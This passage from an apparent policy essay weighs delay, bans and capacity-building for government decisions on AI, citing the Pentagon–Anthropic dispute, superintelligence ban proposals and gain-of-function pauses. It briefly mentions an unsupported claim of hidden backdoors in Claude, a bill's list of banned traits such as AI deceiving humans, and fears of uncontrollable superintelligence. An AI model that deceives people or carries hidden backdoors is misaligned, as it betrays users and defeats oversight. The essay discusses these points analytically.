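Delay leads to more deaths if the AI system is better than the people it would replace and the country needs it during the delay. Suppose that in a war the missile-defence crews stop 90 of every 100 missiles and the AI system would stop 98. If the enemy fires 100 missiles a month and each one that gets through kills five people, keeping the crews in charge leads to 40 more deaths a month. A six-month trial would lead to 240 more deaths during the war, but none in peacetime.

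The total also depends on the system's other mistakes. If it shot down one airliner with 200 people aboard during those six months, and the crews would have recognised the aircraft, the net saving would fall to 40 lives. With two airliners, handing over control would lose 160 more lives than it saved. To know whether delay loses lives overall, a ministry needs the error rates of both people and the system under the same conditions, and an estimate of how often they will have to fire. Neither the strategy nor the published memorandum contains these figures. A ministry could get some of them by running a trial during the delay, which would help it estimate the delay's effect on lives lost.

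The present arrangement also causes harm, which officials may overlook because they are used to it. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report Michael's view that the department has historically used too little AI. If he is right, a procedure that examines only proposals for change will miss the harm of keeping the existing system. Reviewers could correct for this by estimating the deaths and losses expected under both the existing system and the new one.

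The argument about rivals depends on how long a lead lasts. If a six-month delay leaves a country only six months behind, it may be able to catch up or manage with a slightly older system. But the loss may be permanent if the leader can use its advantage to move further ahead. The White House seeks a "decisive and enduring" advantage, which suggests it thinks leads can last. If they can, the option-value argument can favour speed, because falling behind would itself be irreversible.

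However, many delays would not affect a country's lead. The missile-defence ministry could install its AI system tomorrow, let it recommend targets and postpone only disbanding the crews. Firing would be slower for a while, but the ministry's engineers would keep gaining experience. A government that wants to limit the harm from delay can apply the waiting period to the irreversible step alone.

Haste can cause problems too. The law at issue in California required Hegseth to find in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Judge Lin found nothing in the record about which measures his department had considered, and on the morning after the designation Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. According to Bot Mutiny, however, the appeal judges accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break to avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining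 every use of Claude separately, and held that any failure to give advance notice had done no harm. The litigation was still going on in November. Spending a few weeks on the required steps might have avoided some of that litigation, though probably not the underlying disagreement.

### Is delay useless?

Even a delay that does little harm is a waste if it never improves a decision. Delays may fail to improve decisions partly because AI models change so quickly. If a developer releases a new version every two months, a six-month review will end with the model it examined three versions out of date. Hegseth's 30-day target would leave no time for such a review.

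This is a good objection to long reviews of individual models, but a much weaker one to reviews of the authority a model will have. The questions of whether an AI system should be able to fire without human approval, and whether the last crew should leave, change little from one version to the next. A ministry could study them once, write tests that any version must pass, and run them on each new release. The United States already does part of this. Judge Lin noted that the department and its cloud providers test every new version of Claude before approving it for operations.

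Reviewers may also lack the expertise to find problems. The White House wants agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists, and to set up a reserve of outside experts. The government therefore appears to be short of such people, and a review body would have to compete for them. A panel that cannot run its own tests may take a few months and then approve whatever the developer tells it.

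But officials who decide quickly may be just as ignorant. Michael's memo warned of hidden backdoors in Claude. Judge Lin found no explanation in the record of how Anthropic could have used one, and the government later retreated from the claim. An engineer assigned to question the memo might have noticed this gap before Hegseth signed. The error did not settle the whole case, because the appeal judges upheld the designation for a different reason, that Anthropic controls how it trains new versions. But the error shows that when reviewers lack expertise, governments have reason to give them better staff as well as to doubt their judgment.

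Vetoes can also fail because their holders use them for their own purposes. Senior officers might block the AI system to protect the crews' jobs, a rival manufacturer might lobby the review panel, and a small party in parliament might demand a new railway in return for its consent. Michael similarly accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its own public relations.

Officials can abuse the power to hurry a decision in the same way. In Judge Lin's view, they used a law against sabotage to make an example of a critic. Judge Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat itself. A government worried about capture should therefore limit both powers, for instance by requiring anyone who blocks a proposal or waives a review to give written reasons.

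A record of what past reviews did would settle whether delay is useless. It would need to show how often reviewers changed a proposal, whether later events supported the change, and how often reviewers blocked something for unrelated reasons. A low rejection rate would prove little by itself, because officials may drop or repair weak proposals before a panel sees them.

### Is delay illegitimate?

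Hegseth's main complaint against Anthropic was about who had the right to decide. When he announced the designation, he wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, likewise argues that decisions about war must remain with officials who answer to the president and the public.

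There are good reasons for this view. Voters cannot remove a company's executives, and a company can change its owners or its principles without asking anyone. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, an army might be allowed to defend an ally with one AI system but not with another. Anthropic's two restrictions may be wise, but the next company might refuse for much worse reasons.

However, a company does not take command of the army by declining to sell it something. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and could choose another contractor, and he offered to help with the transition. The department had also worked under the two restrictions for some time, and had granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance during that time. The problem is harder when an army already depends on a supplier and cannot leave quickly. The six-month transition suggests that the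 Pentagon was at least partly in this position.

Hegseth's argument also has little force against a procedure that a legislature adopts, because a contract term allowing "any lawful use" doesn't allow unlawful ones. If Congress required a six-month trial before an AI system could fire without human approval, using it that way sooner would be unlawful, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive the trial. A president might still object that Congress was intruding on the powers of the commander-in-chief. But Amodei's complaint that the law is out of date and Hegseth's insistence that only the law should constrain him both give Congress a reason to legislate.

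Elected leaders can still object that such a law would bind them to choices they did not make. Suppose a party wins an election after promising to automate missile defence, then finds that the previous parliament has imposed a two-year waiting period. The defeated majority would control the policy for half of a four-year term. The outgoing government might have passed the rule in its last week to obstruct its successor. MacAskill's case for delay strengthens this objection, because if people will understand AI better in the future, later governments have the better claim to decide.

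How much a rule binds depends on its legal form. Trump rescinded National Security Memorandum 25 with one sentence of NSPM-11, which replaced the Biden-era policy, and the next president could rescind NSPM-11 just as easily. A procedure in a presidential memorandum therefore hardly binds a successor, but it offers little protection for the same reason. A statute lasts until a new majority repeals it, and a constitutional rule usually lasts until a much larger majority agrees to change it.

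An irreversible use of AI can bind future governments more tightly than a decision procedure can. A new parliament can repeal a waiting period in a week, but it cannot undo the publication of a model's weights. The democratic objection to binding future governments therefore supports delay before irreversible steps and counts against it before reversible ones. The objection is harder to apply if waiting would let a rival gain a permanent lead, since the next government could not undo that either.

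To judge whether a delay is legitimate, it would help more to know who wrote the rule, how long a new majority would need to repeal it, and whether voters can remove the people who hold the veto than to have better data on AI systems, which would not settle the question. Drafters could meet much of the objection by letting the current parliament shorten the waiting period by an open vote. A newly elected government could then act as soon as its own members agreed, but a majority determined to disband the crews could also vote to end the delay.

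## The case for bans and the case for building capacity first

Supporters of bans think governments should never approve some uses of AI, however carefully anyone studies them. For these uses, they reject the assumption, shared by supporters and critics of delay, that a government will eventually decide whether to go ahead. They object that a decision procedure implies officials may say yes once they have completed its steps. Other writers doubt that governments know enough yet to write good bans or good procedures. They want officials to hire experts, gather information and learn to test AI systems first.

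### Proposed bans

Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and a fourth colleague have drafted an international ban in some detail. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They think developers using today's methods could not control such a system, and that it would plausibly cause human extinction. Many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, and Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely.

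They reject licensing because nobody knows how to give advanced AI human values, and that includes the regulators who would issue the licences. The coalition would enforce fixed limits instead:

- No one may train a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations.
- Training that takes between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval and monitoring. Smaller projects need neither.
- No one may keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
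- No one may do research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the other limits harder to check.

People could go on using existing models. The halt might last for decades.

The limit on research matters because better algorithms would let a few hidden chips train more capable models. An H100 running at half its top speed for low-precision arithmetic performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. But even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, two years from now the same chips could train an equally capable model in under three months. A coalition that counted chips and ignored algorithms would have to keep lowering its limits.

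US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would permanently ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also halt work on "advanced" systems, whose training takes 10^25 operations or more, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

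For advanced systems short of superintelligence, the bill would require companies to show the department their plans before development and get its approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The default favours caution, since the pause continues if the government never staffs the department. However, a president who disliked the pause could appoint officials who would quickly write weak rules.

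As of September, the bill was unlikely to pass, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), although some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the bill has gained support since Democrats won control of Congress in November, but moderate Democrats may not vote for it. President Trump, who could veto it, describes superintelligence as a race that the United States must win.

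A similar dispute concerns decisions to go to war. Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* collects policy briefs from a project funded by the Australian government. In it, Luba Zatsepina argues that human operators should always oversee AI in nuclear command. Some members of the US Congress want a statutory ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The law professor Ashley Deeks proposes conditions instead. She wants leaders to state whether they may delegate the use of force and by what standards, and she advises states not to replace people with machines that are no more accurate. She adds that an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's.

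However, a system's accuracy may be hard to establish. Deeks warns that another state might corrupt the system's data, or that two states' AI systems might react to each other in ways neither side intended. She suggests that allies test their systems against one another, but a government cannot arrange such a test with an enemy. If a fault would appear only in a real confrontation, reviewers may learn very little about it in a year. This is a better reason for a ban than the seriousness of war.

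### What a ban settles

If a government relies on a decision procedure, a minister who wants to automate missile batteries can choose experts who favor the plan or claim that the decision is urgent. A manufacturer can spend years on a fully automatic system and then argue that rejecting it would waste the investment. If parliament instead forbids any AI system to fire without human approval, the manufacturer has to design for human crews from the start, and the ministry has to keep training them. An officer ordered to bypass the crews knows the order is illegal.

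The country also gives up whatever the automatic system would have added. In a war, it would go without the extra interceptions for the six months of a trial, or for as long as a ban lasted.

Whether a ban is worth this depends on how often reviewers make mistakes and how much harm the mistakes do. In the ministry's original figures, the AI system has an 80% chance of being sound, and a sound system yields a benefit of 10 per period. Suppose reviewers always approve a sound system, but also approve an unsound one with probability *e*, and an unsound system does damage *D*. Once the review is over, the procedure is worth

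0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × *D*

per period, and a ban is worth zero. With the original damage of 30, the procedure is worth at least 2 even if the reviewers approve everything. With damage of 1,000, it beats a ban only if they approve fewer than 4% of unsound systems. For superintelligence, Scher and colleagues in effect think that *D* is enormous and that *e* is close to 1. Few people would say the same about missile defence, where simulated attacks can reveal many faults.

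A ban on one technology can leave other irreversible uses unrestricted. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, the ministry could still install an existing model and disband its crews the next day. A ban on private development also doesn't necessarily restrain the state. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* forbids any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence. A legislature that wanted to bind its own armed forces should name them, because American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the government.

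### Definition, verification and repeal

Drafters can define a banned system by what it can do or by what went into making it. Sanders and Casar mainly define it by what it can do. Their summary of 3 September covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance, whereas news reports of the bill introduced three weeks later mention only systems that exceed it. Either threshold is hard to apply until someone has built the system, and by then the ban has failed. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but it could not prove that no copy remained.

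The bill therefore also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, which include deceiving humans and helping to design biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that this would outlaw models already in use. One of the traits is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the sponsors' press release said current models can automate research to build smarter AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Reason is hostile to the bill, but its objection seems right. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. The present bill does not define that term, so he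 would have to.

Training limits are easier to apply because inspectors can estimate the number of operations before a project starts. But the number is only a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so they set their limit low, at a tenth of the level that would trigger the American bill's pause. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, already exceeds their limit.

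To verify the limits, the coalition would combine records of chip sales, intelligence, monitoring of electricity use and surprise inspections. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips to tell whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues accept that this access could expose secrets, that the United States would lose its lead under the agreement, and that the agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian control. A ban on automatic firing would be even harder to verify, because a software update could let the system fire without waiting for human approval while the approval button stayed on the missile crew's console.

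A legislature can repeal even a "permanent" ban. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that a pause of some years may be necessary but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone (Marcus 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Many supporters of prohibition also set conditions for ending it. Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, along with strong public support. Somebody would have to decide whether that consensus existed. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by an executive council whose only members at first would be the United States and China.

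A ban postpones the need for a decision procedure, and may leave a country without one when the ban ends. If parliament repealed its ban on automatic firing during a war, the minister could disband the crews the same week, without a trial or a waiting period. Parliament could avoid this by including in the same law a procedure that takes effect if the ban ends.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, think it is too early for strict rules but late to start preparing for them. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

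1. Within ten years, AI may bring about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. They call AI of this kind transformative.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what good and harm will come of it, or how best to govern it.
3. Because it would have major military as well as civilian uses, governments will have to oversee it to some degree.
4. Governments need years to build institutions that can do this well, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

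In an earlier draft, Winter and Bullock also assumed that the benefits of transformative AI would probably outweigh its risks. They dropped this assumption, so pessimists can accept the argument too. Winter and Bullock still argue against the precautionary principle using a milder assumption, that new technologies usually benefit society in the long run.

The strictest form of the precautionary principle forbids any risky activity until its supporters prove it safe. Winter and Bullock object that this leaves out the harm a prohibition can do. They suggest that heavy regulation of nuclear power probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. Some scholars defend precaution only against catastrophes such as extinction, arguing that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a nuclear war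 or a pandemic, and that authoritarian states would keep developing it if democracies stopped.

The point about authoritarian states counts against a ban by one country, but much less against Scher and colleagues' agreement, which includes China for this reason. The point about pandemics is harder to answer. Most of AI's benefits would still arrive after a delay, but too late for people who died in a pandemic that AI would have stopped. Even so, a society can usually reverse a delay by building the technology later, but not a decision that causes its extinction.

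Winter and Bullock also distrust governments' forecasts. In 1992 the United States passed a law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They would rather have officials prepare for many futures, and would spend almost without limit on doing so:

- Companies would report sensitive safety information to the government and publish the rest. Auditors would check it, and the law would protect employees who warned officials of serious dangers.
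- Governments would test models themselves and pay for independent testing. They would recruit AI experts at higher salaries and keep a reserve of outsiders to call on in an emergency.
- Agencies would be able to update the definitions in AI laws without waiting for the legislature.

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, shows why updating matters. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying R1, which was among the best then available. An agency could have lowered the threshold much faster than the legislature could have amended the law. The Sanders and Casar bill lets officials adjust the definition of "advanced" AI. But an agency could just as easily raise a threshold, and a company that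 wants an exemption has fewer people to persuade there than it would in a legislature.

### Would governments use the capacity in time?

Winter and Bullock's own examples suggest that knowledge alone may not be enough. They note that epidemiologists in early 2020 dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than flu, and that the International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power for over a decade. Both groups had expertise and data but still expected a fast trend to level off. A well-staffed AI agency could make the same mistake.

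Governments can also lose capacity before they need it. The Biden administration proposed that the most advanced AI developers report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months, and none of them objected to the basic idea. Officials abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. US government testing is also short of money. The United Kingdom gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times as much as the United States gives its counterpart.

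Even a well-funded agency might have no power to act on what it found. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released, without warning, a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If officials learned of such a release a week ahead, Congress would be unlikely to pass a new law in time. In 2023, it passed only 27 bills that became law.

Emergency powers would be faster, but Winter and Bullock chose not to propose expanding them, because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its critics. They cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an example. Their caution is reasonable, but it leaves the plan weakest when a government most needs to act quickly.

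They mention one remedy, the "if-then commitment", a rule that takes effect only when a specified condition occurs. For example, a statute could bar a developer from publishing a model's weights for 30 days if the model passes a set test of its ability to attack computer networks. The agency would have to give written reasons to extend the pause. The pause would give officials time to use the expertise they had built up if the danger was real, and would delay publication by a month if it was not. The statute would also have to say what happens if nobody runs the test, because otherwise a developer could avoid the pause by skipping it.

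The missile-defence ministry would have the same gap. Even if it hired excellent engineers, built a simulator and demanded full test results from the manufacturer, the minister could still disband the crews before the engineers reported. Requiring the minister to wait for the report would add little to the cost of preparing it.

Winter and Bullock come close to such a duty when they discuss the state's own use of AI. They suggest testing whether AI systems refuse illegal orders and prohibiting officials from using any that fail. This ban would depend on testing capacity, so the two approaches can work together. Scher and colleagues' agreement would likewise need chip records, inspectors and technical staff long before it took effect.

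### Where the four positions differ

Whether to delay, move quickly, impose bans or build capacity first depends largely on how rules work in practice. Few of the papers cover every question below, so some entries are inferences from their wider arguments.

| Question | Slow irreversible decisions | Move fast | Ban some uses | Build capacity first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does delay teach anything? | Yes, often enough to justify waiting before an irreversible step | Less than use in the field would | Too little to make superintelligence safe, unless the delay lasts for many years | Yes, if the government has the staff and powers to collect evidence |
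| Does an expiry date make anyone reconsider? | Yes, so major new laws and institutions should have one | It can limit exceptions, such as one-year waivers for suppliers | A ban should not lapse just because nobody renewed it | Regular updating by an agency is more useful |
| Do decision-makers listen to dissent? | Yes, if several institutions share the power to decide | Objectors often cause needless delay | Not reliably enough to trust them with approval | More often, if the law protects whistleblowers and auditors have access |
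| Can a government keep a way back? | Often, if it plans one before it starts | Usually, by replacing parts or suppliers | Not after someone has built superintelligence | Yes, if it keeps model weights secure and acts before release |
| Do rules hold under pressure? | They can, if power is divided and exceptions are narrow | They should give way when they put the country at risk | A flat prohibition holds better than a rule with exceptions | Governments that have prepared will improvise less, but broad emergency powers invite abuse |

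## Does a mandatory waiting period improve decisions?

A waiting period improves a decision only if someone learns something useful before it ends and the decision-maker is willing to act on it. Governments have imposed such periods before going to war, amending constitutions and funding dangerous virus research. Some of these periods produced useful findings, but others ran far past their deadlines, and a government set on war could ignore the waiting period.

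### When the clock starts and stops

Suppose parliament makes the missile-defence ministry wait before it disbands its crews. If the waiting period starts when the minister proposes the change, the ministry can file a one-page proposal early and wait out the period while its engineers are still building the system. If it starts when the evidence is complete, opponents can keep delaying it by asking for more evidence. Parliament could avoid both problems by listing the required documents in the law and starting the period on the day the ministry submits them. A waiting period can also start too late to prevent anything. The 60 days in the American War Powers Resolution, for instance, begin only after a president has sent troops into danger.

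The length of the waiting period should depend on how long the slowest piece of evidence takes to gather. If the system's radar behaves differently in winter storms, a trial has to include a winter. The 30 days of early access to new AI models that the US government has sought would allow time for standard tests but not for a trial that long.

Parliament also has to say what reviewers must produce, or everyone could let the time pass. It must also decide what happens if their work is late. If the wait continues until they finish, slow reviewers can block the plan for years, but if it ends on schedule, the ministry gains by withholding money and data from them. A power to shorten the wait is risky too, because the minister who wants the change is the person most likely to call it urgent.

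### How long a wait is worth

In the two-period example, a wait that settles the question with probability *q* is worth 2 + 6*q*, against 4 for committing at once, so a harmless wait pays only if *q* is above one third. This threshold changes with the length of the wait. Suppose each period lasts a year, and the ministry can wait *t* months and then use the system for the rest of the two years if it still wants to. Waiting is worth

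(24 − *t*)/12 × (2 + 6*q*).

The last two columns of the table assume a trial with a 15% chance of settling the question in each month it is still open.

| Length of wait | Chance of learning needed to match immediate commitment | Chance that the trial settles the question | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% | 39% | 7.6 |
| 6 months | 11% | 62% | 8.6 |
| 12 months | 33% | 86% | 7.1 |
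| 18 months | 100% | 95% | 3.8 |

The ministry learns more from a longer trial but has less time left to use the system, so the best wait here is a little over six months. This result depends heavily on the two-year horizon. If the ministry expected to use the system for twenty years, an 18-month wait would be worthwhile even with a 3% chance of learning.

Harm from waiting raises the threshold. If a one-year wait causes an expected loss of 1, for example because the crews miss a missile that the system would have stopped, the ministry needs a 50% chance of learning to justify the wait. The threshold also depends on the minister cancelling the plan after a bad result. If the trial has a 60% chance of settling the question but the minister has only an even chance of cancelling after a bad result, the effective chance of learning is 30%, and the ministry would do better to commit at once.

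### Waiting before war

In 1913 and 1914 the US Secretary of State, William Jennings Bryan, negotiated treaties to slow down decisions to go to war. Each side agreed to send any dispute that diplomats could not settle to a standing international commission. The commission had a year to report, and neither side could use force in the meantime. Afterwards they were free to do as they liked. Bryan hoped a year would be long enough for tempers to cool and the facts to come out.

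According to *Secretary Bryan's Peace Plan*, the United States had signed 21 of these treaties by the summer of 1914, and the Senate received 20 of them on 24 July. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia four days later. The United States soon had treaties with Britain, France and Russia, but *Effect of Mr. Bryan's Peace Treaties* pointed out in 1915 that it had none with the countries fighting them. The United States went to war with Germany in 1917.

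The United States never fought Britain or France over their wartime disputes, but it probably would not have fought them without the treaties either. Governments are most willing to promise to wait a year before going to war when they do not expect to fight the other country, so the peace between signatories is weak evidence that the delay worked.

The best-known use of a Bryan treaty came much later and was not meant to prevent a war. In 1976 a car bomb in Washington killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean minister, and his colleague Ronni Moffitt. *Decisión de la Comisión para la Solución de Controversias* (1992) records that the United States invoked its treaty with Chile in January 1989, which was 73 years after the treaty took effect. Three years later the commission gave its ruling, the United Nations' *Dispute concerning responsibility for the deaths of Letelier and Moffitt* (1992).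 Both governments found it convenient to have a procedure ready, even though neither needed time to cool off.

The League of Nations, founded in 1920, started its waiting period later, after a dispute had been examined. Article 12 of its Covenant required members to submit serious disputes to arbitrators, a court or the League's Council, which had six months to write its report. Members could not go to war until three months after the ruling or report. A government that still wanted war would therefore have to spend those three months defending its plans against a published finding.

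Italy ignored the waiting period in the League of Nations Covenant. It shipped troops to East Africa for much of 1935 while the League examined its dispute with Ethiopia, and invaded on 3 October. Four days later, the Council found that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. The rule had made the breach easy to identify. Most members then imposed economic sanctions, but these were too weak to stop the war.

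The League's delay had also given Italy time to prepare. A treaty that sixteen American states signed in Santiago in 1923 dealt with this problem by forbidding them to mobilize against each other during an investigation. A waiting period for the missile-defence ministry would need a similar freeze. Without one, the ministry could stop training new crews on the first day and make the change almost irreversible before the wait was over.

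### Two votes with an election between

Some countries make parliament pass a constitutional amendment twice, with an election between the votes. Sweden normally requires the bill to be introduced at least nine months before the election, so that voters have a chance to hear about it. The parliamentary committee on the constitution can waive this requirement, but only by a five-sixths majority.

In Finland, a simple majority in parliament can hold a constitutional amendment over until after the next election, when it needs two thirds of the votes to pass. Parliament can skip this wait if five sixths of the members declare the amendment urgent and two thirds then vote for it. It did this in October 2018 to let the intelligence services intercept more communications. The shortcut requires broader agreement than the ordinary route, so a government cannot use it with a simple majority alone.

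A double vote also answers much of the democratic objection to waiting periods. An outgoing government cannot use it to bind its successor, because the successor has the final say. But voters rarely choose a party because of one amendment, and the same majority may be re-elected and vote the same way.

It is unclear how much such rules change what governments do. Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *Does the constitutional amendment rule matter at all?*, found that a country's habit of amending its constitution predicts future amendments better than the formal difficulty of doing so. But they studied how often countries amend their constitutions, and a second vote might improve amendments without making them rarer.

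### The pause on gain-of-function research

The closest modern precedent for pausing a dangerous technology comes from gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or other agent new abilities. Some virologists wanted to know which mutations would let bird flu spread between people. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape and start a pandemic. In 2014 two accidents at American government laboratories, one with anthrax and one with bird flu, strengthened their case.

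On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause would end only when the government adopted a new policy. Officials expected their advisers to need six months and the policy another three. In a November FAQ, the U.S. Government (2014) said the head of a funding agency could exempt a project by stating in writing that it was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Agencies halted work under existing contracts, but scientists with existing grants could decide for themselves whether to stop.

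The pause lasted 38 months. The NIH, the government's main funder of medical research, hired a company to compare the risks and benefits of the research. Casagrande (2016) explained in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that the company spent eight months estimating how much riskier working with altered viruses was than working with natural ones. Outside experts had much less time to check the results. Klotz (2015) complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* that he had less than a month to comment on a thousand pages, so he dealt with only one chapter.

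The NSABB Working Group's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (May 2016) concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed extra oversight, that existing rules did not cover all of this subset, and that some studies should not go ahead at all. The advisers proposed focusing on work that could produce a virus both highly contagious and highly harmful. This helped officials separate the dangerous experiments from the rest more precisely. But the advisers also suggested a system for collecting data on laboratory accidents, so the government would have to gather some of the most useful evidence after the pause.

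The advisers took 19 months instead of six. The government then took another 19 months, instead of three, to put a policy in place, so about half of the pause came after the advisers had finished most of their work.

The NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* ended the pause on 19 December 2017. From then on, a panel at the health department had to review the riskiest proposals before the NIH could fund them. Officials had already exempted 10 of the 21 paused studies, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The NIH's director, Francis Collins, said the new policy was not "a particularly significant change". The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called it "a small step forward" but thought a proper review would reject such experiments.

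Britschgi (2025) reports in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. He also writes that the NIH kept funding gain-of-function research on SARS-like viruses in Wuhan during the pause, though NIH officials have denied that the work met the definition. Whether or not it did, the agency that funded the research also decided which projects the rules covered.

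A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) directed officials to revise or replace that policy within 120 days. It also required agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research at least until the new policy was ready. Agencies had to report any exception to the White House's science office for review, whereas in 2014 an agency head could grant one alone.

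The science office missed its 2 September deadline. In July the NIH had suspended 40 projects, but critics said many involved low-risk bacteria and fungi and almost none involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a biologist who has long opposed gain-of-function research, accused NIH officials of leaving out the most dangerous projects. Bryce Nickels, who had advised the NIH on the policy, told Britschgi that officials were still arguing about what the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the rules on national security grounds.

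The science office approved the policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and creates an independent review body, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office. Under the NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects would still stay on hold until agencies had set up the review body and written guidance, for which they had another 120 days. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a representative of American microbiologists warned that banning research on how to detect and treat disease carries its own risk.

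Both suspensions stayed in place by default until officials finished a policy, so delays hurt scientists and anyone their work might have helped. The covered experiments stayed on hold, as the government intended, but it is impossible to tell whether this prevented a disaster, since a rare accident would probably not have happened in those years anyway.

### Experiments on time and judgment

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people decide better with more time, and the results depend on the task. Chabris and Hearst (2003), in *Visualization, pattern recognition, and forward search*, used a computer to find the blunders in hundreds of games by 23 chess grandmasters. The players made about five blunders per thousand moves in slow games and about seven in rapid ones. Missile crews also need to recognize patterns and think ahead, so more time might help them too.

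Delay can also calm people down. In an ultimatum game, one player offers to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let me sleep on it*, found that fewer than 20% of players accepted a low offer immediately, but 60–80% accepted after about ten minutes. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2015), in *Cooling Off in Negotiations*, found that a 24-hour wait reduced refusals when players were competing for large lottery prizes but not when they were splitting small amounts of cash. Accepting a low offer is not clearly a better decision, though, because refusing it may be a reasonable way to punish unfairness.

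Another well-known effect mostly disappeared when researchers repeated the experiment. *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) reported that people gave more to a shared fund when they had to decide quickly. Twenty-one laboratories repeated one of its experiments in 2017 with about 3,600 people. Counting everyone assigned to each group, those told to decide quickly gave 0.37 percentage points less than those told to decide slowly, compared with 8.6 points more in the original data. About two thirds of the people under time pressure had missed the deadline. Among those who followed the instructions, quick deciders still gave about 10 points more, but they may have been more generous to begin with.

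Groups do not always do better with more time either. Kelly and Karau (1999), in *Group Decision Making*, asked groups of three to choose between two fictional drugs. Time pressure improved or worsened their choices depending on which drug the members had favoured at the start. Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows, so a cabinet could talk for months without hearing a fact that only a radar engineer knows. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, combined 65 studies and found that groups were eight times less likely to find the best option when each member held only part of the information.

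These experiments lasted minutes or hours, and most participants had little at stake. They are some evidence that slowing down helps with a skilled judgment or an angry response, but they cannot show whether a ministry would learn anything from a year's delay.

### Slack and false certainty

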